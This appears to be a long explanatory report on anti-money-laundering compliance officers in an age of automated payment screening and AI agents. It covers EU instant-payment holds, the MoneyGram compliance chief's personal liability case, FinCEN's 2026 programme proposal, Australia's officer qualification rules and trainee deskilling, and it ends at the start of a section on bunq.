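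Banks can also check customers instead of payments. The Instant Payments Regulation requires this for EU asset freezes and similar sanctions on named people and companies. Banks must compare all customers with the lists at least once a day, and again as soon as the lists change. They may not repeat the check on the payer and payee during an instant transfer. Daily checks work for sanctions because a person is either on a list or not, and a night is long enough to investigate a doubtful match. They work less well for laundering, where suspicion often comes from the payments themselves, so the regulation still lets banks take the steps that AML law requires, including during a transfer.

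In the importer's case, the order to send the $90,000 on came within an hour of its arrival. If the monitoring system raises an alert when the money arrives, an analyst may have most of that hour to restrict the account before the ten-second payment begins. This requires somebody on duty to read the alert promptly, including at weekends. If analysts clear alerts in the order they arrive and are three days behind, they will see this one too late to stop the payment.

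Rejecting a payment gives the analysts more time, because the money stays in the account while they investigate. But unless the bank also restricts the account, the customer can try a smaller amount, a different payee or a cash machine. The bank must report attempted transactions that it finds suspicious, so a rejected payment can still lead to a suspicious activity report.

Reviewing a payment after it settles is the weakest option, because the payee may already have moved the money. But a quick report may still allow the authorities to stop the money in the next account, since a financial intelligence unit can suspend a transaction or an account at the request of its counterpart in another member state.

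A bank probably cannot let every instant payment through and rely on the Article 71 exception. The exception covers cases in which refraining from a transaction is impossible, and a bank whose software can reject a payment is able to refrain. The bank's best argument is that nobody there suspects anything within ten seconds. Article 71 applies to transactions that firms "know or suspect" to be criminal, and a software flag that no one has read is arguably not yet a suspicion. But a supervisor would ask why the bank had arranged its work so that nobody could become suspicious in time. The exception more plausibly covers a payment that looked ordinary at the time and became suspicious only when an analyst saw what followed.

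Payment firms are due to gain further powers to halt payments under a new EU Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament is provisionally due to vote on it on 14 December 2026, and most of it would apply from late 2028 or 2029, as The Paypers reported in *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Payment firms will have to be able to delay suspicious transactions, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, and the receiving firm will have to freeze those it finds suspicious, according to William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*. For instant payments, software will have to decide, at least at first, whether a transaction is suspicious.

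### Does an automatic hold need human intervention?

Article 76(5) lists decisions that require human intervention. The list leaves out payments by existing customers, so software is probably allowed to reject a single one without human intervention. If the list included them, banks could not lawfully let software alone stop an instant payment, and people are too slow to stop one before it settles.

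The answer may change the longer a hold lasts. If software blocks the importer's whole account and nobody looks at it for three weeks, the importer can't pay its staff or suppliers. The business relationship still exists on paper, but a court might well find that the bank had in effect decided not to maintain it. A hold may also move the customer into a stricter tier of due diligence, and that decision is on the list. A bank can avoid both problems by letting software stop the payment and requiring a person to decide within a day or so whether the restriction should continue.

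Data protection law gives some customers further protection through its rules on solely automated decisions with serious effects. These rules cover individuals, not companies, so someone who can't pay the rent because of an automatic block could rely on them, but the importer could not.

### Holds on innocent customers

It is hard to establish how often banks hold legitimate payments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects British banks to record what share of incoming payments they delay, how long the delays last and what share they later release. These are the right figures, but the FCA's 2024 guidance did not require banks to publish them. The FCA planned to collect data through ordinary supervision and consult later on a permanent system. In the EU, banks must report to their national authorities each year the share of payments they reject because of sanctions. Recital 25 states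 that the "large majority" of payments flagged in sanctions screening turn out to be legitimate, but it gives no percentage.

The same is probably true of laundering, again because suspicious payments are rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are suspicious, a cautious rule that stops half of the suspicious ones and only 0.1% of the rest would stop 500 suspicious payments and 999 legitimate ones. About two in three of the customers affected would have done nothing wrong.

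Customers have little recourse when a firm delays a payment. The British delay rule compensates them for interest and charges, but the Financial Conduct Authority reads this narrowly, so the rule doesn't cover an investment missed because of the delay. In the EU, a firm that reports a suspicion in good faith isn't liable for the disclosure, even if no crime took place.

In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), the best-known British case, a couple claimed more than $300 million in damages after the bank delayed several of their payments while it sought consent from the authorities. The Court of Appeal had ruled in 2010 that the bank must prove at trial that it had actually been suspicious. The bank's nominated officer gave evidence, the High Court accepted it, and the couple lost. If software had held the payments without anyone forming a suspicion, the bank would have had no such witness.

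The law encourages banks to hold too many payments, because a bank risks prosecution if it lets a criminal payment through, whereas it may owe a late fee if it stops an innocent one. Commercial staff press for fewer holds, since customers whose payments fail tend to leave.

Article 73 bans banks from telling customers about a report, known as tipping off, and this makes mistakes harder to correct. The ban covers even an analysis that the bank has yet to carry out. An innocent customer could often resolve the bank's concern with one document, but may not know what the concern is. The bank can ask routine questions about a payment or request an invoice, as long as this doesn't reveal that it is considering a report. British banks face a similar ban. Someone has to judge what each customer may be told, and the Financial Conduct Authority considers that a bank will probably need staff who can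 speak to customers in real time. A chatbot with access to the investigation file could easily disclose too much.

A rejected payment reveals information even when the bank gives no reason. If a €50,000 transfer fails within seconds and a €45,000 one goes through, a launderer has learned roughly where the threshold is. Banks can make their rules harder to infer by combining several signals instead of relying on the amount alone.

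### What the officer has to control

When software stops payments in seconds, a compliance officer who can only intervene in individual cases has very little authority to halt them, so the officer needs control over the thresholds. If the bank loosens the cautious rule so that it stops 70% of suspicious payments and 0.5% of legitimate ones, it catches 700 suspicious payments instead of 500, but it stops 4,995 legitimate ones instead of 999. For each additional suspicious payment it catches, it stops about 20 more legitimate ones. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it, but the person who answers for the bank's AML controls should decide. If the payments team can change the setting without the officer's approval, that team has the authority to halt payments, even if the bank has formally given it to the officer.

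The officer also needs a way to release a hold. The Financial Conduct Authority expects British banks to release a delayed payment as soon as they have established that they should, instead of waiting for the fourth day to end. At 20 minutes per payment, staff would need about 500 hours to review the 1,499 payments stopped by the cautious rule, and about 1,900 hours for the 5,695 stopped by the looser rule. Holds also last longer when reviewers are off work. A hold placed at 5 p.m. on Friday lasts 64 hours if they come back at 9 a.m. on Monday. Releasing an instant payment means letting the customer try again, so the reviewer must be able to exempt the second attempt from the rule that stopped the first.

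Software can safely lift some holds by itself, such as when the customer confirms a payee whose name was misspelled. It shouldn't be able to release a payment that a British bank has reported to the National Crime Agency, because under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* only the nominated officer can consent to that payment, and the officer can be punished for consenting too soon.

None of this helps much if the sales department can overrule the officer or have the officer dismissed. Menz recommends that the officer report directly to the board or senior management, so that unrelated business interests don't influence the officer's judgement. The EU regulation protects every employee involved in reporting suspicions from retaliation, which would include the analyst who restricted the importer's account. Independence doesn't guarantee that an officer will act. MoneyGram's compliance chief had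 the power to cut off suspect outlets but didn't use it.

Instant payments also shift commercial pressure from individual payments to the rules that stop them. Sales staff have no time to argue for a payment that software rejects within ten seconds, but they can bring a list of good customers whose transfers failed to the quarterly meeting on thresholds and ask for a looser rule. Their complaint may well be justified, since most of the payments stopped were probably legitimate. The officer needs figures on the illicit payments the rule caught as well as the legitimate ones it blocked, and final authority over whether to change it.

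## Personal liability: MoneyGram's compliance chief and United States rules

Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the American money transfer company MoneyGram from 2003 to May 2008, had the authority a compliance officer needs but mostly did not use it. He could discipline outlets, close them and refuse to approve new ones, as the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel noted in *Federal and State Regulators Target Compliance Officers* (2015). The United States government later sued him personally. Compliance officers followed the case as a test of whether individuals would be held responsible for a company's failures, according to Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017). The case is also a good test of the popular argument about AI that the role needs a human because nobody can punish a program.

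### Forty-nine outlets in Canada

MoneyGram's outlets were typically convenience stores and internet cafes whose independent owners handled transfers as a sideline. Fraudsters talked people into sending them money through this network, and some outlet owners took part in the schemes.

In 2006 and 2007, MoneyGram's Fraud Department, which Haider supervised, proposed a policy for closing or disciplining outlets with a high risk of fraud. Haider had a draft by March 2007. The sales department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt such a policy while he worked there.

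In April 2007 the Fraud Department recommended closing outlets in Canada and gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them. Those 49 had accounted for about 58% of reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes, owned or ran four of them, which had drawn 150 fraud complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. Haider had the final say over closing outlets, but the sales department objected and he left the vast majority of the 49 open.

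Haider admitted all this when he settled the case in 2017, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. He also admitted a failure that matters more to anyone building an automated system: he had structured the AML programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive the Fraud Department's totals of complaints against each outlet. A $2,000 transfer to a corner shop looks ordinary unless the analyst knows that 40 earlier customers have complained about the same shop. MoneyGram filed no reports on numerous outlets with disproportionately many complaints, and it let some of their owners open more outlets. An AI model working from the analysts' data would probably have missed the same outlets, however good it was.

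The government's original complaint included allegations that are not in the admissions prosecutors published. It alleged that Haider learned in 2004 that the Toronto police regarded one outlet as "dirty", and that MoneyGram had received hundreds of fraud reports about the outlet by the time he left, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Thomas E. Haider, Former Chief Compliance Officer*.

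### Suing the officer as well as the company

In November 2012 MoneyGram admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an effective AML programme and agreed to forfeit $100 million. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives American suspicious activity reports and administers the Bank Secrecy Act, later penalised Haider, who had been the company's compliance chief. In its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2014), FinCEN determined that he had wilfully violated the Act and set a penalty of $1 million. The Act allowed more than that. The maximum was $25,000 for each day of a deficient programme, or $4.75 million for the 190 days FinCEN counted, plus up to $25,000 for each of more than 40 alleged reporting failures. The government also asked a court to bar him for some years from working for any financial institution.

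Haider replied that the duty wasn't his. The section that requires AML programmes applies to "each financial institution", whereas the neighbouring provision on suspicious activity reports expressly covers directors, officers, employees and agents. He argued that if Congress had wanted individuals to answer for the programme, it would have named them in the programme section too.

Judge David Doty of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in January 2016, in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider*. The Act's general penalty clause covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates the Act. The clause excepts two sections, but not the one on AML programmes. The government could therefore proceed against an officer who, like Haider, was responsible for designing and overseeing the programme.

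The ruling let the case continue, but Doty made no findings about what Haider had done. He also left open whether a bar would punish Haider or protect the public, which affected how long the government had to ask for one. The case settled without a trial in May 2017, nine years after Haider had left the company. He agreed to pay $250,000, a quarter of the original penalty, and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years, a much narrower bar than the original. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) that the penalty still appeared to be the largest FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual. The settlement also ended Haider's claim that the government had leaked the investigation to the press and cost him a later job.

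### Could anyone punish the software instead?

Software can't be fined because it has no money. Its vendor could pay a fine, but the duty to run an AML programme falls on the financial institution, and a vendor is not the institution's officer or employee. A prosecutor might try to extend the penalty clause to the vendor, since the clause also covers non-financial businesses, but a bank suing under its contract would probably be more likely to succeed. Directors are easier to pursue because the clause names them. But the government would have to show a wilful violation, and a board that saw one summary slide a quarter could plausibly argue that it did not know about the 49 outlets.

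A ban works well on software. A regulator can order a bank to stop using a model, and if 50 banks run the same one, they can all switch it off within days. It took far longer to bar Haider from compliance work for three years. But the prospect of a ban doesn't make a model more careful, and its vendor can sell a slightly different version the next month.

Haider also had to explain his conduct. A model's logs may be more reliable than anyone's memory about which data it had and what score it gave. But only the people involved in the argument can explain why the sales department's objection prevailed, which is the most important question in the case.

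Automation could also make personal liability harder to prove. Part of the evidence that Haider acted wilfully was that he had received the spreadsheets. If a model had instead scored the 49 outlets and stored the results in a database that no manager opened, the company would have held the same information without any individual knowing it. American courts generally treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, so managers who avoid the scores on purpose can still be held liable, but it is harder to hold managers liable if they never thought to look. A firm can make sure someone knows the results fairly cheaply, by naming a person who must receive the model's most serious findings and record a decision on each.

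A program could have closed any outlet after 20 complaints regardless of how the sales department would react, but the sales department had already blocked a closure policy and would presumably have blocked the same policy as a software setting. Doty's reasoning depended on who was responsible for designing and overseeing the AML programme, so it fits whoever can veto such a setting rather well. A company can't change who is responsible by listing a product on its organisation chart.

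### Corporate fines, scapegoats and needless reports

Critics of personal liability can point out that MoneyGram forfeited 400 times what Haider paid, and that fines on firms remain large. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services and required an independent review of its AML programme, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). If such sums are enough to make boards careful, the threat of punishing an officer adds little, and one of the main arguments against giving the role to software fails.

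MoneyGram's shareholders paid in 2012 for choices that managers had made in 2007, and by then Haider had been gone for more than four years. A corporate fine also doesn't stop anyone from taking the same job at another company. But critics of personal liability have a point, because Haider could have been punished personally the whole time and still gave way to the sales department. The threat may have seemed remote in 2007, before the government's push against individuals. One case can't show how much the threat influences officers who take it seriously.

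Personal liability could also make the compliance officer a scapegoat. Haider said in a statement that the sales division had rejected proposals to discipline and terminate agents. He also said that state regulators had audited the AML programme more than three dozen times, and that they and outside experts had found it satisfactory. He was nevertheless the only defendant in the suit. A company might find it convenient to have one person whose job includes taking the blame, especially if that person nominally supervises an AI system that runs too fast for anyone to check.

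The best reply is that liability should follow power and knowledge, as it did here. Haider had the authority to close the outlets and the evidence to justify closing them. An officer who had recommended closure in writing and been overruled by the chief executive would have a much better defence. The penalty clause in effect covers any officer or employee, so the government could also pursue the executive who overruled the recommendation, if that executive acted wilfully. An officer who has no say over a model's thresholds should be hard to punish for what the model misses, which gives firms a reason to give the officer control of the thresholds along with the title.

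Defensive reporting is the harder objection. An officer who fails to report may face a $25,000 penalty, but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer. If keeping quiet about a doubtful case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to that penalty, the expected cost is $25. Paying an analyst to spend two hours writing the report costs more than that, but having an AI agent draft it in a minute costs much less, so the cautious choice becomes filing on nearly everyone. The work then shifts to the investigators who have to read the reports.

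Cases like Haider's need not have this effect, since an outlet with dozens of complaints is not a borderline call. But officers may not trust regulators to pursue only the clear cases. FinCEN argued that holding Haider accountable strengthened the profession. Banking Exchange's *MoneyGram/Haider case*, a trade magazine column, asked whether the penalty would discourage compliance officers or motivate them, and both seem likely. Personal liability is worth keeping for wilful failures, but it is an imprecise way to improve ordinary judgement calls.

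### The officer in American law

The Bank Secrecy Act requires an AML programme to have internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, continuing staff training and independent testing. FinCEN's rules require the firm to designate an "individual" as the officer. American courts ordinarily take that word to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor, because the patent statute defines an inventor as an individual. The American wording is plainer than that of the EU, where the same conclusion depends on related rules and context.

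FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), its April proposal to rewrite its programme rules, gives the fullest recent account of what the officer needs. FinCEN calls the officer's "authority, independence, and access to resources" critical, and expects the officer to be able to make decisions about the programme. It would consider the person's actual position in the organisation, not just their job title. The officer would have to be qualified, and someone whose other duties interfere with AML compliance generally wouldn't meet the requirement. Resources include money, skilled staff and adequate technology. Haider, the most senior employee with direct oversight of both the fraud and AML departments, met much of this description.

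Since the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme must also stay with, and "be performed by", persons in the United States whom regulators can reach and supervise. Banks with large compliance teams abroad feared that they would have to move the work home. FinCEN's proposal reads the duty more narrowly. It requires the officer to be in the United States but lets staff elsewhere carry out some AML functions, subject to strict limits on sharing suspicious activity reports abroad. The American rules protect a regulator's ability to summon the person in charge, so if an analyst in another country can do part of the work without taking over the duty, the same should be true of software.

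### FinCEN's plan to judge programmes by effectiveness

In *AI And AML*, Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao (2026) call the proposal the most significant overhaul of American AML regulations in a generation. The central change separates the design of a programme from its operation. A firm "establishes" a programme by designing one with the four required parts and updating it as risks change. It "maintains" the programme by carrying it out in all material respects.

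For banks, the distinction would determine when regulators may act. A bank with a badly designed programme would be as exposed as before. If the programme is well designed, FinCEN and the bank regulators acting on its behalf would take enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. The bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. Criminal liability would not change.

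MoneyGram could not have used this protection, because the proposal limits it to banks, although FinCEN asked whether to extend it. It probably wouldn't have helped anyway, because having no policy for closing outlets and withholding the complaint totals from the analysts are both design flaws. A bank that adopted a good policy and then ignored it for a few dozen customers would have a better defence. The proposed protection is also worded to cover "a bank", so the final rule should make clear whether an officer could still be personally penalised for a lapse too small for the bank to be punished.

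The proposal is favourable to AI. It would not require any particular technology, partly because new tools may not suit small firms. Banks that experiment responsibly would face no extra risk of enforcement solely for having used new technology. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the agency's director, when deciding whether to act against a bank, would consider whether the bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. A bank would therefore need to show results to earn credit for using a model.

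FinCEN also does not want examiners and auditors to substitute their "subjective judgment" for a bank's own reasonable decisions about risk. They would still check whether the bank's spending matches its risk assessment and whether the bank ignored warning signs, such as a monitoring system that misses a material volume of transactions. But because they would defer more to the bank, more would depend on the officer who decides how sensitive its monitoring should be.

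### Who objected

The anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. (2026) supported the aim but feared weaker enforcement against banks whose programmes look good on paper but fail in practice. It noted that a bank can cut false alerts by improving its system or by making it less sensitive and dismissing staff. Firms could likewise use AI to justify job cuts and weaker human review, it said. FinCEN had written that it does not intend to permit "paper programs", but Transparency International U.S. wanted this backed by a definition under which a serious failure in one business line could count as significant.

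The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argued in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) that a sanctioned company needs only one gap at one bank. Its example was an alleged Chinese network that moved $92 million through North Carolina branches of three large banks. It proposed that any failure to catch certain priority threats, including people under sanctions, should be enough for a supervisory finding. That goes too far, because no bank can catch everything and officers would respond by filing the defensive reports that the reform is meant to reduce. Transparency International U.S.'s definition is the better fix. The foundation was more persuasive about examiners, who see many banks and may recognise a new laundering method before any one bank has written it into its procedures.

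Others wanted FinCEN to cut paperwork further. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote in a letter that they were "deeply disappointed" that the proposal did not change reporting thresholds, including the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. They also urged FinCEN to encourage AI-driven risk monitoring, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). CSBS, the organisation of state bank regulators, welcomed the split between design and operation but preferred that consulting FinCEN be optional.

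The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) shows that banks were still preparing for a final rule in September. Three federal regulators of banks and credit unions have proposed matching rules, which the FDIC published as *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The existing rules apply until final ones take effect.

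### Who checks the model?

American bank regulators have separate guidance on model risk, meaning the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The usual remedy is for people who didn't build the model to test it before use and keep testing it afterwards. Banks have complained that supervisors expect them to apply these principles to AML systems too. FinCEN, which did not help write the guidance, shares some of their concerns. It thinks the principles may be too burdensome and a poor fit for illicit finance, and it plans to work with the bank regulators on the problem.

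The complaint is partly reasonable. A bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with the loans that later default, but it seldom learns whether a closed alert involved money laundering. Validating alert systems the way banks validate credit models may therefore produce a lot of paperwork without showing much about how well the systems work. Yet an AI agent that investigates alerts needs more testing than a fixed cash threshold, because its mistakes are harder to predict. Transparency International U.S. suggested a sensible compromise in which banks would not have to keep an old system running alongside a new one if they had properly tested, validated and documented the new one.

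If regulators relax the model-risk principles for AML, more of the checking will have to come from the independent testing that the Bank Secrecy Act already requires. FinCEN wants such testing to use objective criteria. Testers could, for example, give a sample of closed alerts to investigators who haven't seen the agent's answers and count how often they disagree with it. MoneyGram's auditors could have run an equally simple test by comparing the Fraud Department's list of the worst outlets with the outlets the company had reported.

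## Qualification and sector knowledge: Australia's rules for compliance officers

Since 1 July 2026, Australian law has required even a suburban estate agency to have a compliance officer, though such an agency usually can't afford a specialist, as MoneyGram could. The country's AML law already covered banks, casinos and money transfer firms, and on that date it began to cover estate agents, lawyers, accountants and dealers in precious metals and stones. Estimates of the number of newly covered businesses range from about 80,000 to 100,000, several times as many as the law covered before.

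AUSTRAC, the regulator, is also Australia's financial intelligence unit. The government gave it A$160.8 million in the 2024-25 budget to prepare for the expansion (AUSTRAC, 2026). That is roughly A$1,600 to A$2,000 for each new business, so AUSTRAC can't examine most of the new officers closely, and the firms have to do most of the vetting.

### Who may be the officer

Under the Act, as it stood in the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) in June, a regulated firm must designate "an individual" as its compliance officer. Australia's general statute on interpretation defines an individual as a natural person, which rules out software. The officer must

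- work for the firm at management level, as an employee or under some other arrangement
- have enough authority, independence, resources and information to do the job effectively
- live in Australia, if the firm serves customers from premises there
- be a "fit and proper person".

A new firm has 28 days from its first regulated service to designate a compliance officer, and each day it is late counts as a separate breach. It then has 14 days to give AUSTRAC the officer's name.

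The accompanying rules, in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), list seven matters that a firm must consider when deciding whether someone is fit and proper. Only the first is purely about ability, covering competence, knowledge, diligence and sound judgement, which the firm assesses in light of its own size and complexity. The others are good character, serious convictions, adverse findings by courts or professional bodies, bankruptcy, insolvency agreements and conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include a certificate or a minimum number of years in the job.

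AUSTRAC doesn't expect much specialist knowledge from compliance officers at small firms. *Personnel due diligence for AML/CTF compliance officer* (2026), its form for jewellers, states that the officer "doesn't need to be an AML/CTF expert". (CTF stands for counter-terrorism financing.) The candidate, typically the store manager, must be able to understand the shop's laundering risks, apply its policies and make good use of training material. The form is stricter about character, calling for a criminal record check from the past six months, a search of the bankruptcy register and a search for bad press. A recent fraud conviction would probably disqualify even an expert on laundering.

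The form also calls for a signed statement from the firm's governing body that the officer has enough independence and can deal with breaches. In a very small firm, the owner may be signing this statement about themselves. AUSTRAC's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorism financing (AML/CTF) governance and oversight factsheet* (2025) confirms that one person may be the governing body, the senior manager who approves the policies and the compliance officer. The officer normally has to report to the governing body at least once a year, but this requirement doesn't apply when the same person is both.

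Such an owner has full authority to halt a sale, with no sales department to object, but also earns the commission, which at 2% on a A$1.4 million house is A$28,000. The rules tell firms to consider conflicts of interest that create a material risk of the officer failing in the job, but AUSTRAC evidently doesn't regard owning the business as disqualifying. The main outside check is the independent evaluation that every firm must arrange.

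### What a small firm may buy

Firms may pay others to write their AML programme, monitor their customers or file their reports, but AUSTRAC warns that the firm generally remains liable for any breach. Its guidance has no list of tasks that firms can't outsource, like the six in the EU regulation. Senior managers must approve the risk assessment and the policies themselves.

The Act doesn't require the officer to be an employee, so a firm can use an outside contractor. AusAML, a compliance company, sells a package that includes a named part-time officer. Prices start at A$2,000 a month, or A$200 per transaction, based on an agency that handles about 120 property transactions a year. The contractor should know AML law better than most estate agents do but, like software, will know only what the agency passes on about a sale. The agency would also have to show that someone who works for it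 a few hours a month is at management level.

AUSTRAC expects firms to amend template programmes, and global ones written without Australia in mind, before adopting them. It also provides free templates. Its *Real estate program starter kit* contains a risk assessment, policies, procedures and forms. AUSTRAC says the kit "isn't designed to be used as-is", so somebody who knows the business must adapt it first. This will usually be the compliance officer, who at an estate agency is typically the licensee in charge. If a firm matches the kind of business a kit is meant for, AUSTRAC (2026) will focus on how the firm applies its programme. REIQ's *AML/CTF Toolkit* (2026), from the Queensland estate agents' body, puts appointing the officer before deciding whether to use a vendor, which is the right order because someone has to judge what the vendor is selling.

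In *Guidance for engaging a RegTech* (2020), AUSTRAC accepts that technology can help with risk assessments, due diligence, monitoring and reporting, but it endorses no product. According to QLS Proctor's *Take care with AML/CTF regtech choice* (2025), AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, told software companies in April 2025 that some of the failures AUSTRAC sees come from systems that nobody has tuned to the business's own risks. He said other firms buy a good system but leave their management unchanged.

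AUSTRAC's *Sample checklist for engaging an outsourced service provider* (2026) tells firms to avoid providers who don't know their industry, who can't explain a product's limitations, or who sell everyone the same thing. A general-purpose AI model is a generic product, so a company that resells one to estate agents would have to show what it has added. AUSTRAC's *Our AI transparency statement* promises "clear human oversight, monitoring and decision making" for the agency's own use of AI, but that commitment doesn't bind the firms it regulates.

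### A house in Brisbane

Knowledge of a trade is easiest to see in a particular sale. Suppose a house in a Brisbane suburb is on the market for A$1.4 million, with a tenant whose lease has 18 months to run. A company offers A$1.55 million. The estate agent works for the seller but has to check the buyer too, and may finish doing so after the parties exchange contracts. An experienced agent would find several things odd:

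| Fact | Why it is odd | Where software could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is six weeks old and its only director is 23 | Investors often use new companies, but someone has to be funding this one | Company register |
| The company needs no loan | Normal for a retired couple, unusual at 23 | Contract |
| The deposit came from three people the contract doesn't name | The agent doesn't know who they are or why they are paying | The agency's bank records |
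| The offer is A$150,000 over the asking price, with no rival bidder | Buyers normally start low | The price is in the contract, but only the agent knows there was no rival |
| Nobody inspected the house or ordered a termite report | Termites are a common worry in Brisbane | The agent's diary, if the agent wrote it down |
| The director never asked what the tenant pays | It is one of an investor's first questions | Nowhere |
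| An older man answers the agent's questions for the director | He may be the real buyer | Nowhere |

Software connected to the right records would find the first three facts and half of the fourth. If the agent typed in the rest, a current language model would very likely recognise the pattern, since much of it resembles the warning signs that regulators publish. The agent contributes mostly by being present and noticing what the records don't show.

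The agent can also ask what the company plans to do with the house. If it plans to knock the house down and build four townhouses, the purchase looks much less odd. Developers often set up a company for each project, and they are paying for the land, so they don't care about termites or the rent. But a developer would care about a tenant who can stay for 18 months, so a good agent would ask about that next. A real developer might reply that planning approval will take a year anyway, or that the company has set aside money to buy out the lease. The agent still has to find out who paid the deposit, and the older man may turn out to be a father financing his son's first project.

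Sector knowledge therefore helps a compliance officer clear innocent buyers as well as catch guilty ones. An AI agent could email the same questions and might think of better ones, but it would first need to know about the missing inspection and the man on the phone. If the buyer refuses to answer, the agency must record the steps it took and report suspicious activity, according to AUSTRAC's *Latest guidance updates*.

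### Experience in Europe and approval in the Emirates

The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, expects more of officers at banks and other financial firms. Under its 2022 guidelines, a firm should assess a candidate's integrity, AML skills and understanding of the laundering risks in its business model, and look for experience in identifying and managing them. Senior managers should consult the officer before accepting a high-risk customer. If they reject the officer's advice, they should record the decision and how they will deal with the risk.

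The guidelines also require the officer to have enough time, which is a problem for part-time officers. An agency with 120 sales a year has at least 240 buyers and sellers to check. At half an hour each, the checks take 120 hours a year, or a little over two hours a week. An owner could manage this, but AusAML notes that a sale involving a family trust or a foreign buyer can require verifying a dozen or more people.

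In the United Arab Emirates, a firm needs its supervisor's approval before it appoints each compliance officer. This can stop an unsuitable person from starting, whereas AUSTRAC learns the name up to two weeks after the appointment. If Australia required prior approval, reviewing 90,000 appointments at two hours each would take 180,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 people. Officials would also judge candidates mainly on paper, which favours people with certificates.

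AUSTRAC has so far concentrated on more basic failures. Lauer (2026) reported in *AML/CTF* in October that its first fines for estate agencies went to firms that hadn't enrolled with it. For the year to June 2027, AUSTRAC expects "effort, not perfection" from regulated firms, so it may be some time before a case establishes the minimum an officer must know.

### What a certificate proves

The best-known AML certificate, from the professional body ACAMS, is based on a multiple-choice exam. Passing it is useful evidence that the holder knew the main rules and laundering methods on the day. It doesn't show that the holder understands how people buy houses in Brisbane, or would give up a A$28,000 commission because of a bad feeling about a deposit. AI models also do well on exams of this kind, so the certificate can't justify requiring a human officer.

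The case against the human officer is strongest at the smallest firms. Suppose one house purchase in 500 involves laundering. An owner who handles 120 sales a year would meet such a purchase about once every four years, might not recognise it, and would seldom find out afterwards. A day's training doesn't make up for that lack of experience, and a generic course may not satisfy AUSTRAC, according to EasyAML's *What you need to know about AUSTRAC’s Core Guidance*, a vendor's summary. A current AI model has learned from court cases and official guidance from many countries, and it can read a 60-page trust deed at any hour. It would usually explain how criminals launder money through property better than the owner would, though that doesn't show it would be better at investigating an actual sale.

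The missing termite report stands out to the owner because of their experience of 120 ordinary sales a year. That is a reason to have somebody at the sale who notices things and asks questions, but any competent salesperson could do that, so it doesn't show that the compliance officer must be human. An owner who has just bought into a new suburb may not have the local knowledge either.

Qualification on its own is therefore a weak reason to require a human. If knowledge were all that mattered, a firm should be free to appoint whichever candidate did best in a fair test, and at many small firms that might be the software. Australia's requirements on honesty, conflicts of interest and residence are better reasons to require a human, because an officer can be tempted and AUSTRAC may need to question that officer later. The human officer still needs to be qualified, because one who knows too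 little will accept whatever the software produces.

### Where the next officers will learn

Automation could also reduce the supply of qualified people. Junior analysts at a bank learn by working through alerts, most of them false. The work is tedious, but it teaches them what ordinary customers look like. If an AI agent closes the easy alerts, either the juniors see only the hard ones, without the background to help judge them, or the bank stops hiring juniors. The bank would notice the loss only years later, when it needed somebody to check the agent's work.

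The best evidence that this could happen comes from other fields. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave some Turkish high school students an AI chatbot to use while practising mathematics. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

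Experienced people may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed, such as the doctors' workload. The school experiment is better designed and closer to a trainee's situation, though its mathematics exercises had known answers, which money-laundering alerts often lack.

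A bank can protect against this fairly cheaply by giving trainees a random 5% of alerts to investigate without seeing the AI agent's conclusion, then having a senior analyst go through the cases where their conclusions differ from the agent's. In the earlier example of 10,690 alerts, that would be about 535 cases. This work would also test the agent regularly. Australian rules already require training that fits each person's function, at the start and throughout the job. For an analyst whose function is to check an AI agent, that training ought to include practice at investigating without one.

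## A bank that went to court to use AI: bunq against the Dutch central bank

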